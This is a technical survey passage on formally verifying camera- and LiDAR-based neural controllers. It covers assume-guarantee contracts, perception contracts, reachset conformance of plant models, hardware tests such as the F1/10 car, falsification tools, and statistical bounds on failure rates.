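Many results about camera-based loops prove that the loop is safe if the perception error stays within a bound, and give separate evidence that it does. A contract makes this division explicit. It is a pair $(A, G)$, where a component guarantees $G$ about its output as long as its input satisfies the assumption $A$. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the reading is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps it at least 5 mph below the speed limit never speeds.

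### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ for the claim that every system which contains the component $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The simplest rule for combining two such claims is

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\, M_1 \,\|\, M_2,\, P\rangle}.$$

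Here $M_1$ is the controller and the plant, $M_2$ is the camera and its network, and $P$ is the safety requirement. If $M_1$ is safe whenever the estimates satisfy $A$, and $M_2$ always produces such estimates, the whole system is safe.

Combining a perception contract with a control contract can be circular if both describe a whole drive. A camera needs to see the lane markings to measure a car's position in its lane, so the perception contract guarantees that the estimates are always accurate if the car is always in the lane. The control contract guarantees that the car is always in the lane if the estimates are always accurate. Suppose that after ten seconds the car leaves the lane and the estimates become wrong. Neither component has broken its contract, because neither assumption held for the whole drive.

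### Induction over time steps

Contracts about single steps avoid the circularity. Let $p_k$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane at step $k$, in metres, and let the network's estimate be $p_k + v_k$. The controller corrects half of the estimated distance, and wind moves the car by up to 0.5 m:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k - 0.5\,(p_k + v_k) + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.5 .$$

The car must stay within 2 m of the centre. If $|p_k| \le 2$ and the error is at most $e$, the next distance is at most $1 + 0.5e + 0.5$, which is no more than 2 m if $e \le 1$. The controller is therefore safe for any error up to 1 m, and the proof needs three facts:

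1. The car starts in the lane: $|p_0| \le 2$.
2. The perception contract: if $|p_k| \le 2$, then $|v_k| \le 1$.
3. The controller's contract: if $|p_k| \le 2$ and $|v_k| \le 1$, then $|p_{k+1}| \le 2$.

By induction, the car never leaves the lane. Engineers who replace the camera have to check only the perception contract again.

The argument works because of the delay in the loop. The error at step $k$ depends on the current position, and the command affects only the next position, so each fact follows from earlier ones. Two components that respond to each other instantly have no such order. If one sets $x = y$ and the other sets $y = x$, then "$x \le 1$ if $y \le 1$" and "$y \le 1$ if $x \le 1$" are both true, but $x = y = 5$ is still possible.

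Splitting the induction step can also reduce computation. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) compares a joint check of the network and plant with a check split into parts. The joint check took about a minute for the smallest networks and timed out after an hour for larger ones. The split check took seconds, even for a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons.

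### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

The 1 m limit is stricter than necessary. In the lane example, the car is sure to stay in the lane exactly when the estimate lies between $2p_k - 3$ and $2p_k + 3$. This condition is the weakest assumption because it permits every estimate that keeps the car safe. On the centreline, the estimate can be anything from −3 to 3 m. At the right-hand edge, where $p_k = 2$, it can be anything from 1 to 7 m, which is up to 5 m too high but only 1 m too low.

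Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) had proposed contracts for the inputs and outputs of networks, but left open how to derive them from the requirements for the whole system. The 2023 method does this automatically. Păsăreanu and colleagues applied it to a 24-layer version of TaxiNet. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the taxiway's centreline and 35° of its direction. In the coarsest model, distance and heading each have three ranges, and the controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The calculation has four steps:

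1. Combine the models of controller and plant, and let the estimates take any value at any time.
2. Work backwards from the failures to find the estimates after which the aircraft can no longer avoid one.
3. Group together the situations that a monitor could not tell apart, and treat a group as unsafe if any member is.
4. Remove every estimate that leads to an unsafe group. The remaining sequences of estimates form the assumption.

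The combined model has 99 states, but the assumption has only seven. When distance is divided into 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. The calculation doesn't examine the network, so it is unaffected by the network's size.

The result tolerates many errors. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m right of the centre and points more than about 12° to the right, the network may report that the aircraft is near the centre or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both. If it reported both, the controller would go straight on instead of turning left.

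Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because the network is complex and there is no precise model of the images it receives. They suggest using the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the network's estimates violate it. To find out how often this would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and built a probabilistic model. The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

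According to the error rates listed with the model, when the aircraft is on the right and points to the right, the network gets both ranges correct about 31% of the time. It gives an acceptable estimate about 74% of the time, so the contract is much easier to meet than perfect accuracy. The monitor would still stop the aircraft about one time in four in that position.

The monitor also depends on a very simple plant model. The monitor receives only the estimates, not the aircraft's true position, but it can compute that position from the commands because, in this model, the aircraft starts on the centreline and each command has exactly one outcome. If wind could also move the aircraft, the monitor would have to account for several possible positions and would permit fewer sequences of estimates, or possibly none.

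### Perception contracts learned from images

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out that the weakest assumption takes no account of the network that engineers have. A perception contract describes a particular network's errors as well as the errors that the loop can tolerate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a formula relating true values to estimates. If a pair satisfies the formula, acting on the estimate keeps the system inside its invariant, whatever the values of unobserved variables such as speed. The formula must also hold for all the acceptable estimates that the network produced on a set of sample images.

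Their tool finds such formulas with the same kind of loop that Chang and colleagues used for Lyapunov functions. Here the learner proposes a decision tree that fits the samples, and the solver searches for a pair that satisfies the tree but lets the system leave the invariant.

The researchers tested the tool in simulation on Hsieh and colleagues' lane-keeping car and crop-row robot. For the car, their first invariant required a combined measure of distance and heading error never to grow. This was too strict, because if the car is slightly right of centre and the network places it slightly left of it, the controller steers it further right. They therefore applied the requirement only when the measure was above 1.0, which still keeps the car in its lane.

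They divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions and used 24,144 images. With varying speed, the tool found a contract for every region, as it did for all 25 of the robot's regions. On images from 800 new simulated drives, the car's contracts correctly separated acceptable from unacceptable estimates in 99.9% of cases in regions where all the training images had been safe, and in 89% elsewhere. An earlier method by Hsieh and colleagues was faster, taking about 5 seconds per region compared with the tool's more than 90. But because it uses simple shapes, it left out about half of the acceptable training estimates in the unsafe regions.

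When the car is near the edge of the lane and faces outwards, the network often fails and the controller drives off the road. A contract for this unsafe region only identifies which estimates would have kept the car on the road. It does not make the region safe. Astorga and colleagues also accepted some contracts when the solver returned only false counterexamples, although they acknowledge that they had not proved them.

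Later work uses perception contracts for other purposes. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function and look for the conditions, such as lighting, under which a vision-based landing system remains stable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse, to infer from an observation which states the system could be in.

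### A racetrack made of contracts

Contracts can also link successive parts of a task. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, studied a model racing car that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Its tracks consist of straights, left and right turns of 90°, and left and right turns of 120°. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, and the proof has two parts:

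- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
- The exit region of every segment lies inside the entry region of every possible next segment.

Induction over segments proves that the car safely completes any track built from these pieces, including one that was never simulated. The car isn't given the track layout in advance, so another network predicts the segment type and selects the controller. Because the prediction can be wrong, the proof covers the predictor and controllers together, including periods when the wrong controller is in use.

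Dividing the task also made training easier. The combined controller finished a lap, but single networks trained on a complete track never did, even with more neurons.

The entry region is only about 10 cm wide on a track 1.5 m wide, and the car's heading must be correct to within a fraction of a degree. Even so, each of the four turns needed 1,000 verification runs that took between 6 and 12 hours on average, for a total of about 36,500 computing hours. Only about 5% of this time went into analysing the networks. Most of the work arose because the car reads its sensors only ten times a second, so it can travel up to 25 cm into a segment before the controller reacts. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 runs of two to three hours. The LiDAR model has no measurement noise, so a real sensor would need its own error contract.

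### Calculating with contracts

In a large design, engineers need to know whether dozens of contracts fit together before the components exist. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, introduced a tool that performs these calculations. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes its main operations:

- Composition calculates the contract of a system from those of its parts.
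- The quotient finds the contract of a missing part. For one step of the lane example, the missing part is the camera, and its contract is the 1 m error limit.
- Refinement checks whether one contract can replace another, which requires it to assume no more and guarantee no less. A camera accurate to 0.5 m in any light can replace one that guarantees 1 m in daylight.
- Merging combines contracts about different aspects of the same component, such as its accuracy and its delay.

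Researchers have used Pacti for aerospace design and, according to Păsăreanu and colleagues, with probabilistic model checking to evaluate a complete chain of autonomous functions. The tool accepts only linear inequalities so far. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a braking contract would need a linear approximation. Pacti also works only with contracts, so showing that each component meets its contract requires separate verification.

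### When the bound holds on 99.9% of frames

For a vision network, that evidence is usually statistical. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, for example, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) turn each estimate into a set that contains the true value "with high probability". But the induction in the lane example needs the error bound to hold at every step.

Suppose the 1 m bound holds on 99.9% of frames and the camera takes 30 frames a second. A minute then has 1,800 frames. If failures are independent, the probability that the bound holds throughout is

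$$0.999^{1800} \approx 0.17 .$$

To raise this to 0.99, the bound could fail on only about one frame in 180,000.

Real failures are rarely independent, because consecutive images are almost the same. The loop can make matters worse, since a bad estimate may steer the car towards the edge of the lane, where Astorga and colleagues found that the network often fails. The same failure rate of 0.1% can therefore have very different consequences:

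| Pattern of failures | Minutes without a failure | Minutes with at least two failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 0.2% |
| Exactly one every 1,000 frames | 0% | 0% |
| Random bursts of one second | 94% | 6% |
| Whole minutes either good or bad | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The failure rate per frame is therefore almost useless for predicting how often the contract holds for a minute. A broken contract also does not always lead to an accident. If the car in the lane example is on the centreline and the network understates its position by 3 m, the car moves at most 2 m and is still in the lane. A second such error can move it to 3 m from the centreline. If the controller acts on every frame, independent failures break the contract in 83% of minutes but rarely endanger the car. One-second bursts of failures break it in only 6% of minutes, but in nearly all of those minutes the car could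 leave the road.

A more useful contract would limit the number of consecutive failures, or give a probability for a whole run, as Waite and colleagues do with conformal prediction. The probabilistic TaxiNet model does neither. It draws each estimate based only on the aircraft's current state, so it can represent a place where the network often fails, but not glare that lasts several seconds.

Correlation also changes how engineers should collect evidence. If about 300 independent test minutes contain no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of minutes are free of failures, regardless of how failures cluster within a minute. Five hours of video from a single drive on a sunny afternoon would not be enough, because its 300 minutes are not independent.

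## The plant model and the real machine

A perception contract covers the sensor's errors. The plant's equations have errors too, and a proof applies to the real machine only if the model allows for them.

### Disturbance and conformance

Model uncertainty is everything the engineer does not know about how the machine moves. It includes uncertain parameters such as mass, effects that the equations leave out, and outside influences such as wind. Proofs usually represent it as a bounded disturbance. If the model predicts the rate of change $f(x,u)$, the disturbance is whatever is missing from it,

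$$w(t) = \dot x(t) - f(x(t), u(t)),$$

and the proof must hold for every signal $w$ that stays within a set $W$. This covers model errors of any origin, provided $W$ is large enough. It can be wasteful, though. A car's unknown mass stays the same throughout a drive, but a disturbance may change at every moment.

Conformance is the relation in which a model's behaviours cover those of the real system. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three versions, from weakest to strongest:

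- Reachset conformance: at each time step, the model's reachable set contains every output the machine can produce.
- Trace conformance: the model can reproduce every complete sequence of outputs.
- Simulation conformance: the model can also reproduce the states behind those outputs. Checking this requires measurements of the whole state.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) argues that the weakest version of conformance is enough to prove collision avoidance, and that it allows simpler models with smaller uncertainties. This argument needs care in a feedback loop. Suppose a gust pushes a drone 1 m to the left or right. In the model the drone then stays where it is, but the real drone swings to 1 m on the other side. The model is still reachset-conformant, because the possible positions of both the modeled and the real drone are −1 and 1 m at each step. It stays conformant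 if a command fixed in advance shifts the second position.

If a controller reads the first position and commands an equal move back, the modelled drone ends up at 0, but the real one ends up 2 m from the centre. An analysis that follows the model's trajectories would therefore wrongly prove that the drone returns to the centre. To include the real outcome, the analysis has to combine every position in one step's set with every command, which gives final positions of −2, 0 and 2 m. Trace conformance avoids the problem by ruling out this model, which cannot reproduce the real drone's swing.

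*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. As the drone example shows, this can hold only if the component models are combined in the cautious way. With four subsystems that each come in three variants, engineers can then analyse 12 subsystem models instead of 81 complete systems.

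### Widening a model until it covers the data

Take the car from the section on control envelopes, which brakes at 6 m/s². The model predicts that it slows from 30 to 24 m/s in one second. In a test, the measured speed after one second is 24.3 m/s, so the model is wrong as it stands. If the deceleration may lie anywhere between $6-\alpha$ and $6+\alpha$, the reachable speeds after $t$ seconds are

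$$[\,30 - (6+\alpha)\,t,\ \ 30 - (6-\alpha)\,t\,].$$

The smallest $\alpha$ that covers the measurement is 0.3 m/s². In the worst case the car then needs 79 m to stop instead of 75 m. If another test gives 24.5 m/s, $\alpha$ has to grow to 0.5 m/s², and the worst-case stopping distance increases to 82 m.

Real systems have many such widths, and enlarging one may make another unnecessary. ConfID, a method by Lützow and colleagues, starts from an existing model and chooses all the widths together. It solves a linear program that makes the reachable sets as small as possible while they still cover every recording. For a nonlinear model, it also adds enough uncertainty to compensate for the errors of its linear approximation.

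Older methods required engineers to assume the size of the uncertainty before looking for parameters that fitted the data. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, report that on real robot arms often no parameters fitted, so researchers had to enlarge the assumed uncertainty by hand. Those researchers also discarded outliers, which is reasonable when looking for the most likely parameters, but a safety proof has to cover an outlier if the machine really behaved that way.

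One measurement outside the reachable set refutes conformance, but no finite number of measurements inside the set can prove it, because the definition covers every permitted start and every sequence of commands. The recordings may also fit several models. If the 0.3 m/s discrepancy came from the speed sensor and the brakes were perfect, the car would stop in 75 m. A sensor error and a braking error could both fit every one-second test but would give different stopping distances.

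A probability is the most that data can supply. With $n$ recordings and $d$ adjustable widths, ConfID's model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

For a simulated pendulum with five widths, 500 recordings give an average coverage of at least 99%. They also give a stronger guarantee, that coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the 95% to 98% at about the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

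These figures assume that recordings and later runs are independent samples from the same source. If engineers choose manoeuvres that excite the machine especially well, the guarantee applies to that mixture of manoeuvres and may not extend to ordinary use. Dry-road recordings also don't show how the car brakes on a slippery road.

### A pendulum whose verdict depends on timing

Uncertainty sets can absorb many errors, but a proof also depends on choices that engineers may not think of as uncertain. The competition's single pendulum, whose verdict changes with the controller's timing, obeys

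$$\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8T,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $T$ is the torque. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and may be moving away from upright at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 s to 1 s, the angle must stay between 0 and 1.

The network meets this requirement when each command is held for 0.05 s, but not with continuous feedback. In immrax's simulation from the largest starting angle and speed, the pendulum is still outside the required range at 0.5 s.

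More frequent feedback can make a loop miss a deadline, as a simpler example shows. Suppose $x$ starts at 1 and the controller commands the rate $-2x$. With continuous feedback, $x$ is $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ after 0.5 s. If each command is held for 0.05 s, $x$ shrinks by a tenth per period and reaches $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. The held command is slightly too strong by the end of each period, because $x$ has shrunk since the controller read it. If $x$ must be below 0.36 by 0.5 s, only the held command meets the requirement. The same effect may occur in the pendulum, although Sasaki and colleagues give no cause. Holding a command can also prevent convergence. With the rate $-50x$, continuous feedback converges quickly, but the held command multiplies $x$ by −1.5 in every period.

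A property proved under one timing model may not hold under the other, so engineers have to use the model that matches their computer. For a digital controller, that is normally the sample-and-hold model, but the proof covers only a sampling period of exactly 0.05 s with no delay. The benchmark also sets gravity to 1 and friction to 0. If its units are metres and seconds, gravity is about a tenth as strong as on Earth, so neither verdict applies to a laboratory pendulum.

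The proof model can also differ from the simulator used to train the network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a neural controller for highway driving. They proved in differential dynamic logic that a car in a single lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, for unlimited time and with varying reaction times and braking forces. They found that the training simulator, highway-env, did not match the written specification. They tried to repair the inconsistencies and found many counterexamples that pointed to faults in the training environment.

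### Tests on physical machines

Most of the hardware studies here test plant models or conventional controllers. In the newest, Lützow and colleagues built reachset-conformant models of a car's brake system from test-bench measurements. One model covered all the operating conditions and hardware variants. They also modelled a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone.

ConfID's hardware data came from a KUKA industrial robot with six joints. The researchers used two recorded trajectories to fit the friction and took windows of five readings, 0.1 s apart, from 34 others. They filtered the recordings first, so the guarantees apply to the filtered signals. For reachset and trace conformance, they left out uncertainty in the motor torques because including it would have made the bounds on the linearisation error diverge.

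Contact is harder to model because a robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, used a hybrid automaton with uncertainty in both the motion and the switching time. They identified the models on two robots with three degrees of freedom each. Liu and colleagues' earlier work on robots with conventional controllers bounded the tracking error, the velocity estimation error and the control inputs. The drone flights mentioned earlier tested runtime assurance, not a verified network.

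In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) put verified neural controllers on a real vehicle, a small racing car called the F1/10 that steers by LiDAR. The car drove in a square circuit of hallways. Its throttle was constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and the network chose a steering angle of up to 15° ten times a second.

The plant model had four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The researchers fitted its parameters to the car and assumed that the car did not slip sideways. For the LiDAR they calculated where each beam would hit a wall. If the wall is at a perpendicular distance $d$ and the beam is at an angle $\varphi$ to the perpendicular, the reading is

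$$y = \frac{d}{\cos\varphi},$$

up to a maximum of 5 m. Beams almost parallel to a wall are difficult for a verifier. With $d$ = 0.75 m, turning the car by one degree can change a reading from 4.3 to 4.8 m. Near a corner, a beam may also hit any of several walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

The specification required the car to start within a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway, drive for 7 s through a turn, and never come within 0.3 m of a wall. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each. The researchers trained them with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3.

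Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 LiDAR beams. Four others exceeded the time limit, and the tool crashed on the last one. With 41 beams, Verisig handled only a smaller network, and the analysis did not finish within 24 hours for two of the 100 pieces of the starting range. It could not verify any controller with 61 beams. The car's scanner has 1,081. Analyzing the networks took only about 10% of the computing time, and most of the rest went to the models of the car and its LiDAR.

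All 12 controllers with 21 beams, including the five that Verisig had not verified, then drove the real car. Each made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
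| 4 not verified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 not verified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Reflections caused the difference. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction, as if the hallway were open. Even after the researchers covered most of the surfaces, some beams still failed and caused crashes. When the researchers removed five beams near the corner in simulation, the controllers crashed in similar ways. One verified controller, which had crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway, was safe in only 24% of these simulated runs.

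The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes that every beam returns the true distance. But they show that the verdict was a poor guide to the real car's behaviour. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway, where verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs. But unverified controllers were safe about as often, in 45 of 50 runs. A controller that a tool fails to verify may still be safe, so this does not show that verification is useless. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm was a much better guide than the verdict. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60.

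The proofs for the two verified DDPG controllers needed a finer division of the starting range than those for the verified TD3 controllers, which the researchers take as a sign of sensitivity to small changes in the input. All 240 runs together lasted only 28 minutes, so the figures for single controllers are rough. A controller that is safe in nine of ten runs could have a true success rate from about 55% to over 99%.

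### Measuring the gap

Engineers can send the same commands to the simulator and the machine and record the largest difference in each run. They then add the largest difference from all the runs to the simulator as a disturbance. If $N$ runs are independent and come from the same source as later ones, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of later runs will exceed this bound, with confidence

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

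As with the test minutes for contracts, 300 runs give 95% confidence for $\varepsilon$ = 1%, and a retrained network needs new tests.

A single number is too cautious where the simulator is accurate. A simulation-gap function, which can itself be a neural network, instead gives a separate bound for each state and command. To extend it from tested points to the points between them, engineers need a limit $L$ on how quickly the gap can change:

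$$\text{gap}(z) \le \text{gap}(z_i) + L\,\|z - z_i\| ,$$

where $z$ contains the state and the command and $z_i$ is the nearest tested point. The guarantee then needs no assumption about how often each state occurs, but it is only as good as $L$. Sudden effects such as contact, skidding or a reflected beam may have no usable limit. The number of tests also grows quickly. With four state variables and two commands, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, a million tests are necessary to have one within 0.1 of every point in each variable.

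Conformal prediction, which earlier provided error bounds for cameras, can also account for a change in conditions. If no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$ between the recorded runs and the new ones, a bound that held with probability $1-\alpha$ still holds with probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$. To keep a 95% guarantee when $\delta$ is 3%, engineers calibrate for 98%. However, they need to know $\delta$, which they cannot determine from the old recordings.

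$\delta$ was large for the racing car. One controller was safe in nine of ten runs with some of the hallway's shiny surfaces covered, and in none of ten with them uncovered. Uncovering them raised the probability of a crash by about 0.9, so a 95% guarantee from the covered hallway would guarantee almost nothing in the unmodified one.

### Too wide or too narrow

If the uncertainty is wide, the reachable set may touch the unsafe set even though the machine is safe, but if it is narrow, the proof succeeds and may not apply to the machine. When the braking car has to stop within 80 m, the proof succeeds for $\alpha$ = 0.3 m/s² and fails for 0.5 m/s², and a single additional test can change the result.

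A model that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide. It produces a "verified", and engineers may discover the mistake only when the machine fails, whereas they notice the "unknown" that a wide model produces. This is a good reason to start with wide sets and shrink them as evidence arrives. For design changes, Lützow and colleagues similarly suggest enlarging the uncertainty as soon as a part changes and then recalibrating it with new measurements.

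A proof can also fail because the real machine is unsafe. If the model of the racing car allowed five beams to fail near the corner, no sound tool could verify the controllers that crashed in simulations with missing beams. The real car crashed for the same reason, so it would be a mistake to blame the failed proof on the model's wide uncertainty. Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a controller that tolerates missing beams.

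Engineers can often still prove safety under the wider model by requiring less of the machine. A car that brakes at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road cannot stop within 80 m from 30 m/s, but it can from 21.9 m/s, so a proof is still possible if the car drives more slowly. Engineers can also restrict the proof to dry roads and let the car drive faster there, but then something has to detect a wet road before the car needs to brake.

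A larger $\alpha$ helps only with errors that the model can represent. The racing car's model had no term for a beam that misses a wall, so no amount of uncertainty in the car's speed or steering would have covered the readings that caused the crashes.

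## Searching for failures and repairing controllers

A single failing trajectory settles an "unknown" verdict and gives engineers something to repair.

### Falsification, verification and statistical testing

Falsification searches for a trajectory that violates the specification. It needs only a simulator, so it works with controllers of any size. Finding a violation shows that the system is unsafe, at least in the simulator, but the system may still be unsafe if the search finds none. Manganaris and colleagues therefore place falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification.

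Statistical testing estimates how often a system fails, using runs that must be independent samples of the conditions in which the system will operate. A falsifier instead uses each result to choose the next run, so 40 of its 100 runs could end in a crash even if the failure rate in use is one in a million. But random sampling can miss failures that a directed search finds, as it did in Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu.

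### A safety margin to minimise

A search needs to know how close each run came to failing. Signal Temporal Logic supplies this as a number called robustness, $\rho$, which is positive if a run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, list the rules for calculating it. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest. For the cruise-control rule this gives

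$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 5}\bigl(D(t) - 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}(t) - 10\bigr).$$

If the ego car again ignores the lead car and holds its speed, $\rho$ is about 38 m for the most favourable starting state and about 15 m for the least favourable. A falsifier would move towards smaller gaps, a slower lead car and a faster ego car, and end at 15 m without finding a failure. If the rule applied for 8 s, $\rho$ for the least favourable state would be about −16 m, making that state a counterexample.

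Falsification is therefore a minimisation problem over starting states and disturbances. The margin $\rho$ usually has many local minima, and each evaluation requires a simulation. S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, offers simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, among other methods. Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and keeps the change if $\rho$ falls. If $\rho$ rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, which lets the search escape from a local minimum. The "temperature" $\tau$ falls as the search proceeds. A change that adds 2 m to the margin has a 37% chance of being kept at $\tau$ = 2 m, but only a 2% chance at $\tau$ = 0.5 m. Genetic algorithms combine and alter the inputs that gave the smallest margins. Breach, a similar tool, also offers the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps a small cluster of points and repeatedly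 replaces the worst one.

The units in a specification can mislead the search. In one of Tsujio and colleagues' test systems, a car must always keep either its speed below 100 mph or its engine speed below 4,300 rpm. At 90 mph and 3,000 rpm, the margins are 10 and 1,300, and "or" takes the larger. Going faster at the same engine speed leaves $\rho$ at 1,300, so the search can't detect that higher speeds bring the car closer to a violation. Dividing each margin by the variable's typical range reduces this problem.

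### Using reachable sets to narrow the search

RampoNN looks for faults in branching control code. If the code has $k$ possible paths and runs $H$ times, there are up to $k^H$ sequences of paths, or about a million for four paths and ten runs. The tool calculates which commands each path can produce and bounds $\rho$ for groups of sequences. It discards every group whose lower bound is positive and passes the uncertain ones to S-TaLiRo.

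Tsujio and colleagues report that this shortened the search by up to 98.27%. S-TaLiRo alone reached the three-hour limit without finding the violations that need long sequences. The controllers in these tests are ordinary programs, and the neural network models the plant, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a neural controller. Discarding a group is safe only if the assumed bound on the learned plant model's error is correct.

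In one case study, the researchers used the tool to debug the engine's controller. It found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. They added a rule for speeds above 80 mph, which removed that violation but created another, which the tool found in 64 seconds. It found no violation in the third version after 17 minutes.

### Describing traffic scenarios

A test scenario for a self-driving car has to specify the road, the traffic and everyone's behaviour. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, names four levels of detail for these scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. If a car turns right and meets a pedestrian, a functional scenario describes this in ordinary words, and an abstract one describes it in a formal language. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a pedestrian who sets off after 7 to 15 s, and a concrete one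 fixes every value.

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language for writing scenarios. A program defines a distribution, for example over the distances between cars in heavy traffic, and each sample from it is a concrete test. The VerifAI toolkit draws samples, either at random or with an optimiser, runs them in a simulator, calculates $\rho$ and records the failures.

If a car relies on a perception network, its images add a huge number of possible inputs. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019) therefore divide the search into two steps. They first compare how the loop behaves when perception is always right and when it is always wrong. Where the outcomes differ, a perception error can determine whether the system fails, so they then search there for images that the network misreads.

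Adaptive stress testing, which researchers applied to ACAS X, searches for the most probable failure. The simulator assigns a probability to each random event, such as sensor noise. The search algorithm chooses the events and receives a reward for reaching a near collision through likely ones. Designers learn more from a failure that ordinary noise can cause than from one that requires ten extreme disturbances in a row.

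### Do simulated failures recur on a track?

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated tests with runs of a real car. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The tests varied the pedestrian's starting delay, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. The pedestrian's centre had to stay more than 2.5 m from the car's centre, which is 2.1 m behind its front bumper.

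The researchers ran 1,294 simulated tests in a digital copy of the track, and 2% violated the rule. VerifAI drew these tests at random, so the 2% estimates a failure rate, but only for pedestrians whose three values are spread evenly over the chosen ranges. The researchers then selected seven tests and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
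|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures therefore often recurred on the track. If simulated results were unrelated to track results, a split at least this uneven would occur just under 1% of the time, assuming independent runs. But the true recurrence rate for the unsafe tests could be from about 24% to 91%, and with only two such tests, the result may not hold in other scenarios.

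The simulator was much less reliable for single runs. One test had a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in one track run. In another test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m across five track runs. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The recordings also provided evidence about what to repair. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, its planner alternated between yielding and overtaking, so a better perception network would probably not have prevented them.

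### What a search without failures shows

The rule that bounded the gap between simulator and machine also bounds a failure rate. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the largest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that the failure rate is below a target, engineers need at least this many runs without a failure:

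| Target failure rate | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The formula does not apply to an optimiser's runs, because they are not independent. It also does not cover conditions outside the sampled distribution.

Track tests can rarely provide such numbers. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take 120 half-days for one junction and one pedestrian.

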